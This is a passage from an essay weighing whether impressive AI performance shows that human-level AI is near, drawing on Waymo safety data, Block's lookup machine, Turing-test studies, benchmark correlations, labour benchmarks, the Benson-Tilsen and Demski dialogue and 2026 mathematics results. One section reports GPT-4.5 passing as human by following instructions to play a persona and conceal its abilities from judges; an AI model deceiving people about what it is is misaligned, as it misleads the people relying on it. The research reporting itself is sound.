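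*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. When the report came out, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A few million miles could be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are far more common, but Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety against deaths by test driving alone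 before they put the cars on sale.

Ten years later, the distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. These are the company's own figures, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind an earlier set passed peer review. In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars are now much safer than people on the roads they use, though Quartz also notes that these are only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

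Waymo's cars still make mistakes that few human drivers would. They drove into closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered the same construction site near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other cities and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but at the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

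A passenger would be very unlikely to discover this weakness by taking rides. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles between July and September. At that pace, they would have driven about 14 million miles in the 40 days of the incidents, so they entered closed lanes less than once per million miles. Someone who rode 10,000 miles a year would wait more than a century, on average, to see this.

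The rule of three would not have helped her either, because it assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. A car may handle ordinary roads perfectly and still fail most of the time at a particular kind of lane closure. Its failures are rare only because such closures are rare. Since all the cars run similar software, they are also likely to make the same mistakes.

Repairs also need testing. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator is examining whether a 2025 software recall stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

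A passenger may also not realise that people help the car. Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive because staff in remote centres assist the cars, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides, so a passenger on a single ride would probably see none and might conclude that the car never needs a person.

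### How far the comparison with cars goes

The perfect ride did have some value as evidence. A passenger would have been roughly right to expect driverless taxis in several cities within about ten years, but wrong to expect that people would soon stop needing driving licences. Karpathy uses the need for licences as his standard when he says self-driving is still nowhere near done.

Patel gave several reasons why AI might move from demonstration to everyday use faster in other kinds of work than in driving. A mistake at a desk usually does less damage than a crash. Today's general models already have much of the perception and common sense that developers of self-driving cars had to build. And another copy of a program is much cheaper than another car. Karpathy readily accepted that software spreads more easily than anything physical. He was less sure how much common sense the models provide,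 and he pointed out that one error in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people.

An AI can also be human-level without being ready for every job. It needs only the reliability of a capable adult, and capable adults make plenty of mistakes. If an accountant makes an error in one return out of 50, a few hundred returns are enough to show whether an AI does about as well. Short tests are less useful in jobs where competent people fail very rarely, such as air traffic control. As with self-driving cars, an AI can perform well for months and still have a failure rate that no employer would accept in a person.

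### Choosing the questions oneself

Someone who uses an AI system every day chooses the tasks herself, so its owner can't show her only the best of 20 trials. Each success on a task she picks at random therefore has the full likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 again.

Months of use also make the test much longer, since thirty questions a day for six months come to about 5,400. If she checked every answer and found no mistake, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 1,800. In reality she will find some mistakes and can estimate the rate by counting them. Karpathy told Patel that he is "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations and finds one he can interact with only "a bit better", because a product still has to work in real conditions. That is a good reason to discount a single evening, but a weaker reason to discount six months in which she has relied on the system for her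 actual work.

She may, however, start selecting tasks without noticing. If the system botches her travel bookings twice, she might stop asking it to book travel, and by the summer it would do well at nearly everything she asks. Her record would then cover only the tasks she chose, just as Waymo's covers only the roads the company chose. She could correct for this by picking tasks at random from her working week, including ones she expects it to fail, and recording every result.

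A single user also still can't expect to find very rare failures, or mistakes she lacks the knowledge to recognise. A developer with millions of users can find many of the rare failures, as Waymo's fleet found the lane closures, but she will learn of them only if somebody reports them.

Ruling out a trick or a demonstration of selected cases raises her credence that human-level AI is near only from 46% to 49%, using the invented numbers from earlier, because she never thought a trick very likely. Two thirds of the remaining 51% is her credence that the system's ability is real but narrow.

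## Whether strong performance on some tasks shows general ability

When a new colleague analyses a difficult contract well in his first week, people assume, usually correctly, that he can also learn the filing system, remember what a client said and notice when a meeting is going badly. The guest makes the same assumption about the AI system when she goes from "it talks better than my friends" to "it could do what my friends do". If she is wrong, the system does talk well but lacks some of the other abilities her friends have.

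### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every population they studied. A single factor, which Spearman called general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

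Suppose that skill in conversation and skill in planning have a correlation of 0.5 among adults (an invented figure). Someone who talks better than about 98% of adults is two standard deviations above average. The best guess is that they are one standard deviation above average at planning, or better than about 84% of adults. Their skill in conversation is therefore useful evidence of their skill in planning, but some people who talk that well still plan badly.

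Much of the inference from a person's performance on some tasks to general ability rests on abilities that almost every adult has, such as remembering this morning, learning a new route to work and sticking at one task for a week. Someone who hears a stranger talk well can conclude that he has these abilities without knowing how they correlate with talking well. Mental tests measure how people differ beyond these shared abilities.

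A machine may lack the minimum general ability that people share. Deep Blue, for example, could not have learnt noughts and crosses from someone explaining the rules. Spearman's correlations between test scores don't automatically apply to machines either, because they describe how people differ from one another.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that talks perfectly and can do nothing else. He used it to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

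In an hour-long Turing test, a judge and a machine type messages to each other. Anyone can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. An imaginary team of programmers writes out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's personality consistent, they ask each time what one person, Aunt Bubbles, would say.

The machine stores all these conversations. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

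The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but it only looks its replies up. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the argument include the verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge makes only 30 remarks and has only 1,000 sensible choices each time, the programmers would need 1,000^30, or 10^90, conversations, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't weaken Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is and requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

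The guest is talking to a real machine, and no real machine could store enough ready-made conversations to cover an evening on subjects of her choice. The system must have worked out most of its replies from something vastly smaller than Block's table, so it can handle remarks nobody prepared it for. The evening is therefore good evidence that the system has some generality.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, an observer could in principle tell that the machine lacks intelligence without examining how it works inside.

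But one part of Block's argument holds up against both replies. The programmers prepared for only one hour of conversation, so the machine has nothing to say in the 61st minute, whereas the real Aunt Bubbles would go on talking. The two performances are identical for the first hour but justify opposite predictions about the next minute. This is because a prediction about what comes next depends on what produced the performance so far, and people know a good deal about what produces conversation in humans.

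An hour of good conversation with Aunt Bubbles is excellent evidence that she can do other kinds of work, such as planning a lunch for six. The same hour with the machine is no evidence of that, because the machine only repeats stored replies. A modern AI system falls between them, since it remembers some of what it says and works out the rest. The person talking to it often can't tell from the quality of an answer whether the system remembered it or worked it out.

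### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

AI systems have now passed a short version of Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judges and as human witnesses. Each judge exchanged messages with a human witness and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the person.

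Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was picked 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time, which suggests that the judges weren't guessing. A year earlier, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran an easier version in which each judge talked to one partner. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

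GPT-4.5 got its 73% only when the researchers told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, it scored 36%. The longer instructions made it hide some of its abilities and gave it no new ones. This helped because judges who identified the human by a lack of knowledge were right unusually often. The system in the thought experiment, which seems smarter than anyone the guest knows, would probably have failed the same test.

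Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Turing imagined questions from almost any field of human endeavour. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges made small talk 61% of the time and asked about knowledge or reasoning 12% of the time, and the median game lasted eight messages. Longer games, expert judges or a reward for correct answers might have produced different results.

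The model's passing the test is not evidence of general ability. The researchers think it could not have passed on style alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair defence of the result, but a person can also seem human while displaying hardly any ability. For example, a judge would credit a bored undergraduate who types four words at a time with all the abilities of an adult, because he is an adult.

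### Exams and human mistakes

Exams show the same difficulty more precisely. A teacher can check whether a child understands subtraction with six problems, because children tend to misunderstand it in a few familiar ways, such as forgetting to borrow or always taking the smaller digit from the larger. If the problems catch each of these mistakes, a child who solves all six can almost certainly subtract. But a machine might subtract perfectly unless the answer contains a 7. No child makes that mistake, so the teacher wouldn't have thought to test for it, and the machine could easily get full marks.

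*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) gives a general argument that a test designed for people is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone set for a concept if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. Such a set can be short only because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A model that misunderstands it in other ways could answer the whole set correctly and still get other cases wrong. The paper calls these cases potemkins.

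In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would be very unlikely to make it.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues took 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked seven models to define each concept, and then to recognise examples of it, produce new examples and edit existing ones. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. Among the concepts they had defined correctly, the potemkin rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other two tasks. On the recognition task, a rate of 100% is equivalent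 to random guessing, so 55% means a wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time. The researchers also used an automated procedure, in which models marked their own answers, and estimated the rate at 62% or more. They found that models contradicted themselves too, for instance by rejecting their own examples of a concept.

These rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes. The argument about human tests doesn't depend on the rates, but its weakness is the assumption that only people who understand a concept would define it correctly. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in a simple game, so definitions may not be good keystones even for people.

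The guest is less likely to have been misled than if she had only asked for definitions, because she watched the system apply ideas to her own argument and change its explanation when she got lost. She is most likely to have been misled where she treated one skill as a sign of another. An adult who could explain project management that well would usually have managed a project, but the same inference may not hold for the system.

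### What the scores have in common

A machine's abilities might still be correlated, even if not for the same reasons as a person's. Researchers can check this by testing whether AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) also tend to do well on others, just as Spearman compared people's scores across mental tests.

The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that does well at one kind of task usually does well at other kinds. At a correlation of 0.73, one ranking accounts for about 53% of the variation in another (0.73 squared).

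Researchers have also looked for a few underlying factors that would explain all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, separates models that are "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps at mathematics from models with the opposite profile. David Ilić's earlier analysis of 1,232 models, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain the scores of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Researchers repeatedly find a large common factor, although the number of factors evidently depends on which models and tasks they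 include.

On these figures, machines look at least as general as people, for whom a common factor accounts for about half of the variation. This doesn't give the guest what she wants, for two reasons.

One reason AI models' scores on different tasks correlate is that the models differ greatly in age and size. Among children between five and fifteen, shoe size correlates well with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations for this reason, even where current models differ from one another.

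The more serious problem is that a correlation doesn't measure how well the models perform. If every model's bookkeeping score fell by 30 points, the correlation between bookkeeping and mathematics would not change, because the models would still come in the same order. From a high correlation, the guest can therefore infer that the best conversational system is probably one of the best AI bookkeepers, but not whether any AI system can keep books.

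When an observer learns that a person keeps books better than most adults, she also learns how good that person is at it, because she knows roughly how well adults keep books. For a machine, she has to find out the level separately for each kind of work.

### From tasks to jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures that level for freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real projects from 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. An AI system must complete each whole project by itself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which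 the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder attributes that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Developers have since released stronger models, but in July a leading model that could probably have given the guest the evening she had still fell short of the professional on about five of every six projects.

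A score of 16% isn't necessarily far below human level, because the index compares one AI system with 358 freelancers, each working in their own field. Hardly any adult could design a building, animate a film and write a web application to a professional standard, so very few people would score 16% on the whole set. But a capable adult could learn one of these trades in a year or two and then do most of the projects in it. On the definition by cognitive work, the AI's breadth doesn't make up for its lower success rate within a trade.

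Even a very high score would leave some of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and written it down. Their colleagues at Epoch AI later gave six models 11 realistic tasks from the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate Epoch.

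AI companies are the employers most likely to have given AI all the work it can do. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The 88% counts a change whether an engineer rewrote half of it or typed a single sentence of guidance, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people did. It also comes without a comparable rate for human programmers, who ask each other for help too. It does show that the company had not been able to leave most of its programming to AI, even though programming is one of the things AI does best. AI can still be valuable when it needs human help. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considers AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according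 to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

OpenAI published comparable figures a month later in *Research acceleration* (2026). Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its coding agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These skills sound similar to an outsider, so one who had seen only how well the agents monitored training would have badly overestimated how well they could write this code.

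*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle. For the same models and a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as high as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as high as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out the messier parts of real work. The size of the gap is uncertain because his estimates convert one benchmark scale into another and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but only a very large error could account for a factor of 33.

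The guest can do a small version of this comparison herself. If she has ruled out a trick, her credences from the earlier example are 49% that human-level AI is near, 34% that it is not and the system's ability is narrow, and 17% that it is not and the system's ability is broad. She then gives the system a job that has little to do with conversation, such as reorganising a charity's accounts. Suppose she puts the chance of success at 70% if human-level AI is near, 30% in the narrow case and 90% in the broad one. (The first figure is below 90% because human-level AI could be near even if this particular system is narrow.) Her credence that human-level AI is near rises to 57% if the system succeeds and falls to 37% if it fails.

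Success would lower her credence in the narrow case from 34% to 17%. Only about half of the 17 points she takes from it would go to "near", because a system with broad ability would also have done the accounts if human-level AI were still far off.

### Whether the gaps are closing

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies behind AI researchers' long record of overconfidence. The first is to think that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every success on a particular task is a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

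Another of her fallacies concerns names. Researchers call a benchmark "reading comprehension", a program beats the human score on it, and newspapers announce that machines read better than people. The name has turned success at one set of questions into a general ability. (The remaining two fallacies are that what is easy for people must be easy for machines, and that intelligence is all in the brain.)

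Mitchell's warning that a benchmark's name can overstate what it tests still applies to every benchmark in use. Her objection to treating progress on narrow tasks as progress toward general intelligence has lost some of its force, because when she wrote, most AI successes came from systems built for one purpose. Deep Blue's successors improved only at chess, whereas each new language model has tended to improve at law, programming and poetry together. Such broad improvements could well lead toward general ability, but people disagree about whether they will extend to all abilities at a similar speed.

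Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think strong performance on some tasks does not show general ability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this gap is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for a proof or a program that a computer can check in seconds, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, since nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. When Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

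METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it added open-ended work to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, which is the work METR's own staff do. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some of the abilities that METR measured were still growing exponentially.

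The opposing view is that people mistake weaker performance on a task for a lack of progress on it. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, mostly about philosophy and AI safety, models have come steadily closer to the judgement of human experts, and on the present trend they will match it in the first half of 2028. On a realistic test of legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% of them.

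Todd gives two reasons to expect this to continue. First, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that take longer to check, only more slowly. Second, what a model learns from checkable tasks partly carries over to others. He concedes that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and research taste (a sense of which experiments are worth doing) may be improving more slowly than average.

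Evidence from ordinary work supports his view. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI's abilities jump suddenly in narrow areas (waves) or rise everywhere together (tides). Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 work tasks, which showed mostly broad improvement. The study included only tasks that consist of text and that a language model could attempt, so it cannot show whether AI is improving as broadly at the rest of a job.

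Part of the dispute is about how to measure the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Suppose that AI systems scored 60% on checkable tasks and 5% on open-ended ones last year, and score 95% and 20% this year. The gap has grown from 55 points to 75. But if systems scored 20% on checkable tasks two years ago, open-ended work is two years behind and may be following the same path. Once scores on checkable tasks are close to 100%, the gap in points can only stay the same or shrink. The delay in years is therefore better for forecasting, provided that open-ended work is following the same path.

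Todd's case is weakest where it infers general ability from trends on particular tasks. A trend can be plotted only for tasks that can be scored, and tasks that are easy to score are probably easier to train on as well. There is no such trend for running a department well, for example. The legal test and the freelance projects are much closer to real jobs than a mathematics exam is. The rapid rise in scores on both is good evidence that progress carries over to some less tidy work, but weaker evidence about work that nobody has yet devised a test for.

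A system that talks like an expert but can't run a project would not be human-level, so the guest would have been mistaken to infer that it could do what her friends do. But if Todd is right about the delay, she could still be right that human-level AI is near, because a delay of two years, or even six, fits easily within the ten years that count as near.

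## When success shows that a task needed less intelligence than believed

If a machine does something that people thought only a general intelligence could do, either the machine is generally intelligent or people were wrong about the task. General intelligence here means ability that carries over to nearly every kind of cognitive work. Often an observer can't tell which is true, so she should raise her credence in both.

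Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a "missing update" in how people tend to respond to language models in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He agreed that the models had turned out surprisingly general and that their existence should somewhat shorten people's forecasts. But he thought people should also have concluded that the models' behaviour turned out to "not require as much general intelligence as we thought".

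### How one observation moves two beliefs

Suppose that before the guest sees anything, she has a credence of 10% that the system is generally intelligent and 20% that a system could behave this way without general intelligence. (Block's machine, which looks up every reply, shows only that this is possible in principle.) She treats the two questions as independent. A generally intelligent system would always show the behaviour. Any other system would show it half the time if the behaviour doesn't need general intelligence, and never if it does.

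Among 1,000 guests in her position, 100 are facing a generally intelligent system, and all of them see the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't need general intelligence for 180 of the other 900, and half of those, or 90, see it too. The remaining 720 never see it. So 190 guests see the behaviour, and 100 of them, or 53%, are facing a generally intelligent system. The behaviour doesn't need general intelligence for the 90, nor for 20 of the 100, since a generally intelligent system can also do things that don't require it. So among the guests who see the behaviour, it doesn't need general intelligence for 110 out of 190, or 58%.

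So the first belief rises from 10% to 53%, and the second from 20% to 58%. The new probabilities add up to more than 100% because both beliefs can be true at once.

Let g be the prior that the system is generally intelligent, t the prior that the behaviour doesn't need general intelligence, and r the chance that a system without it shows the behaviour when that is possible. After the observation,

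P(system is generally intelligent) = g / (g + (1 − g)tr)

P(behaviour doesn't need it) = t(g + (1 − g)r) / (g + (1 − g)tr).

With r at 50%, different priors give very different results.

| Prior: system is generally intelligent | Prior: behaviour doesn't need it | After: system is generally intelligent | After: behaviour doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 82% | 22% |
| 10% | 20% | 53% | 58% |
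| 10% | 50% | 31% | 85% |
| 1% | 20% | 9% | 93% |
| 30% | 20% | 81% | 35% |

Someone who was nearly sure that the task needed general intelligence will mostly conclude that the machine has it, while someone who was nearly sure that the machine lacked it will mostly conclude that the task didn't need it. Both can reason correctly from the same demonstration and disagree more afterwards than before.

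Failing to make the second update leads to overconfidence when the next system comes along. Suppose an unrelated team shows the guest another system that behaves the same way, and she again starts with a credence of 10% that it is generally intelligent. The first time, the behaviour had a likelihood ratio of 10. Now that she has a credence of 58% that the behaviour doesn't need general intelligence, the ratio is only about 3.5, so her credence should rise to 28%. If she never made the second update, it will rise to 53% again.

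In the earlier example about the evening, the guest had already allowed for much of this by giving a narrow system a 60% chance of impressing her.

### Chess as a mistaken sign

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. That was reasonable when every good chess player was a person. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry.

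Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 and a match the following year. It examined around 200 million positions a second. After the first win, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

In the numerical example, this happens when the guest finds out that the system is not generally intelligent. This rules out the 100 of the 190 guests whose system is generally intelligent, and for all of the remaining 90 the behaviour doesn't need general intelligence. Her credence that the behaviour doesn't need it rises from 58% to 100%.

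Deep Blue's success at chess was easy to interpret because its engineers knew how it worked and what it couldn't do. Nobody can tell from a language model's design how much of its skill would carry over to other work, so a successful demonstration could mean either that the model has broad ability or that the task needed less intelligence than believed.

### Whether the models can do anything new

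In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated this with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski in a written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski initially gave about a 50% chance that a general intelligence rapidly improving itself without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current line of work would lead to AGI by 2030. Both meant systems far more powerful than human-level AI as defined here, so these figures don't show how likely they thought it was that human-level AI is near. But much of their disagreement was about what one can infer from a model's successes.

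Benson-Tilsen claims that a strong mind probably depends on several deep ideas about how to learn and think, which evolution found through an enormous search. People have found few of them so far, and a computer program won't contain them by accident. The models' impressive performance is weaker evidence that developers have found these ideas than it would otherwise be, because training on a vast amount of human writing could explain much of it.

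He therefore looked for evidence in places where human writing helps less. One was performance on truly new tasks, where he thought the models did badly. Another was learning from few examples, since the models needed far more data than a person does. He also pointed out that a human who knew everything a model knows could do a great deal that the model couldn't. A child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then learns the word for it, whereas he thought a language model gets the concept from people who already have it.

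Demski accepted most of these observations. He had used a chatbot as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and found no flaw in its explanations. But it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it usually gave a plausible argument that assumed the conclusion. He said newer versions made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot.

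Demski doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models had reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that this meant the models did much worse with less data. Demski's point was that he had once thought the models' way of learning was too crude to achieve even that, so he had been wrong about the limit. He also argued that training on human writing can't take a model far beyond what humans write, but that training on problems whose answers a computer can check has no such limit.

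They also disagreed about the trend. Demski compared AI progress to water rising quickly against a dam whose height nobody knows. Benson-Tilsen answered that people had just fully opened another dam upstream. The water behind it was human writing, which developers can use up only once. On his view, the rise shows how much ability developers could extract from human writing, and is weak evidence about what they can do without more of it. Demski thought that plenty of progress was still on its way, and that it could open up a second source of progress by helping researchers combine and test the ideas about AI that people already have.

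### The ability that is always missing

Demski's sharpest objection was that the missing ability always seems to be whatever AI can't do yet. He had cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. He took this as a small sign that models can form a concept without copying it. Benson-Tilsen said the model had only attached a name to something it already had, which was "not the important part". To Demski this felt like "god-of-the-gaps arguing", a term for finding God in whatever science has not yet explained. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had jokingly made the same complaint decades earlier, saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

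But Demski also saw that the missing update makes this risk hard to avoid. To learn that conversation needs less intelligence than people thought, someone has to look at what a good conversationalist can't do, and whatever she picks will be something AI can't do yet.

He had himself expected that a machine this fluent would also have much more "actual understanding", and the language models surprised him. He drew no single conclusion from this, which is one reason his forecast had a shorter and a longer scenario. In the shorter one, there is no missing update. Fluency and understanding do belong together, and he was wrong only to expect them at the same time. Today's models are like the first aeroplanes, and ordinary improvement will bring the rest. In the longer scenario, which he mostly left implicit, Benson-Tilsen is right that fluency never needed the other abilities, so its arrival is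 not evidence that they are coming.

The two scenarios look the same at the time of the demonstration, but they lead to different expectations about the following years. If the scenario with the shorter timeline is true, the models should start doing new things without anyone having a deep new idea about intelligence. By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his credence from 50% to about 30%.

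When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen was reluctant, because he thinks the tasks people can turn into benchmarks are short, easy to score and similar to one another, which makes them poor signs of general intelligence. Still, he repeated three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: independently come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as their own, independently do insightful science, and match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought the 300 should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

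### Mathematics in 2026

The blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people once gloated about how bad language models were at mathematics. OpenAI announced solutions to those ten problems in August 2026 and released results on 372 more on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model. Of the 372, the model solved 63% completely and proved special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

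A list of successes doesn't give a success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Its failures on the other 66 don't show that it is less able than people, because no person had solved those problems either.

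djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, also worked from a list that includes the unsolved problems, and ranked them by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and eight times the previous record for a full year.

These successes led people to look for what had made the problems easier than they seemed. Many of the early successes were on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what sets those problems apart. Another suggestion was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a machine might find one by trying huge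 numbers of candidates, much as Deep Blue tried moves.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers took this idea seriously. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), he noted that language models could also prove difficult statements, but that nearly all their most famous results were counterexamples. He wrote that to make the idea convincing, someone would have to say what counts as a counterexample and why language models should be especially good at finding them.

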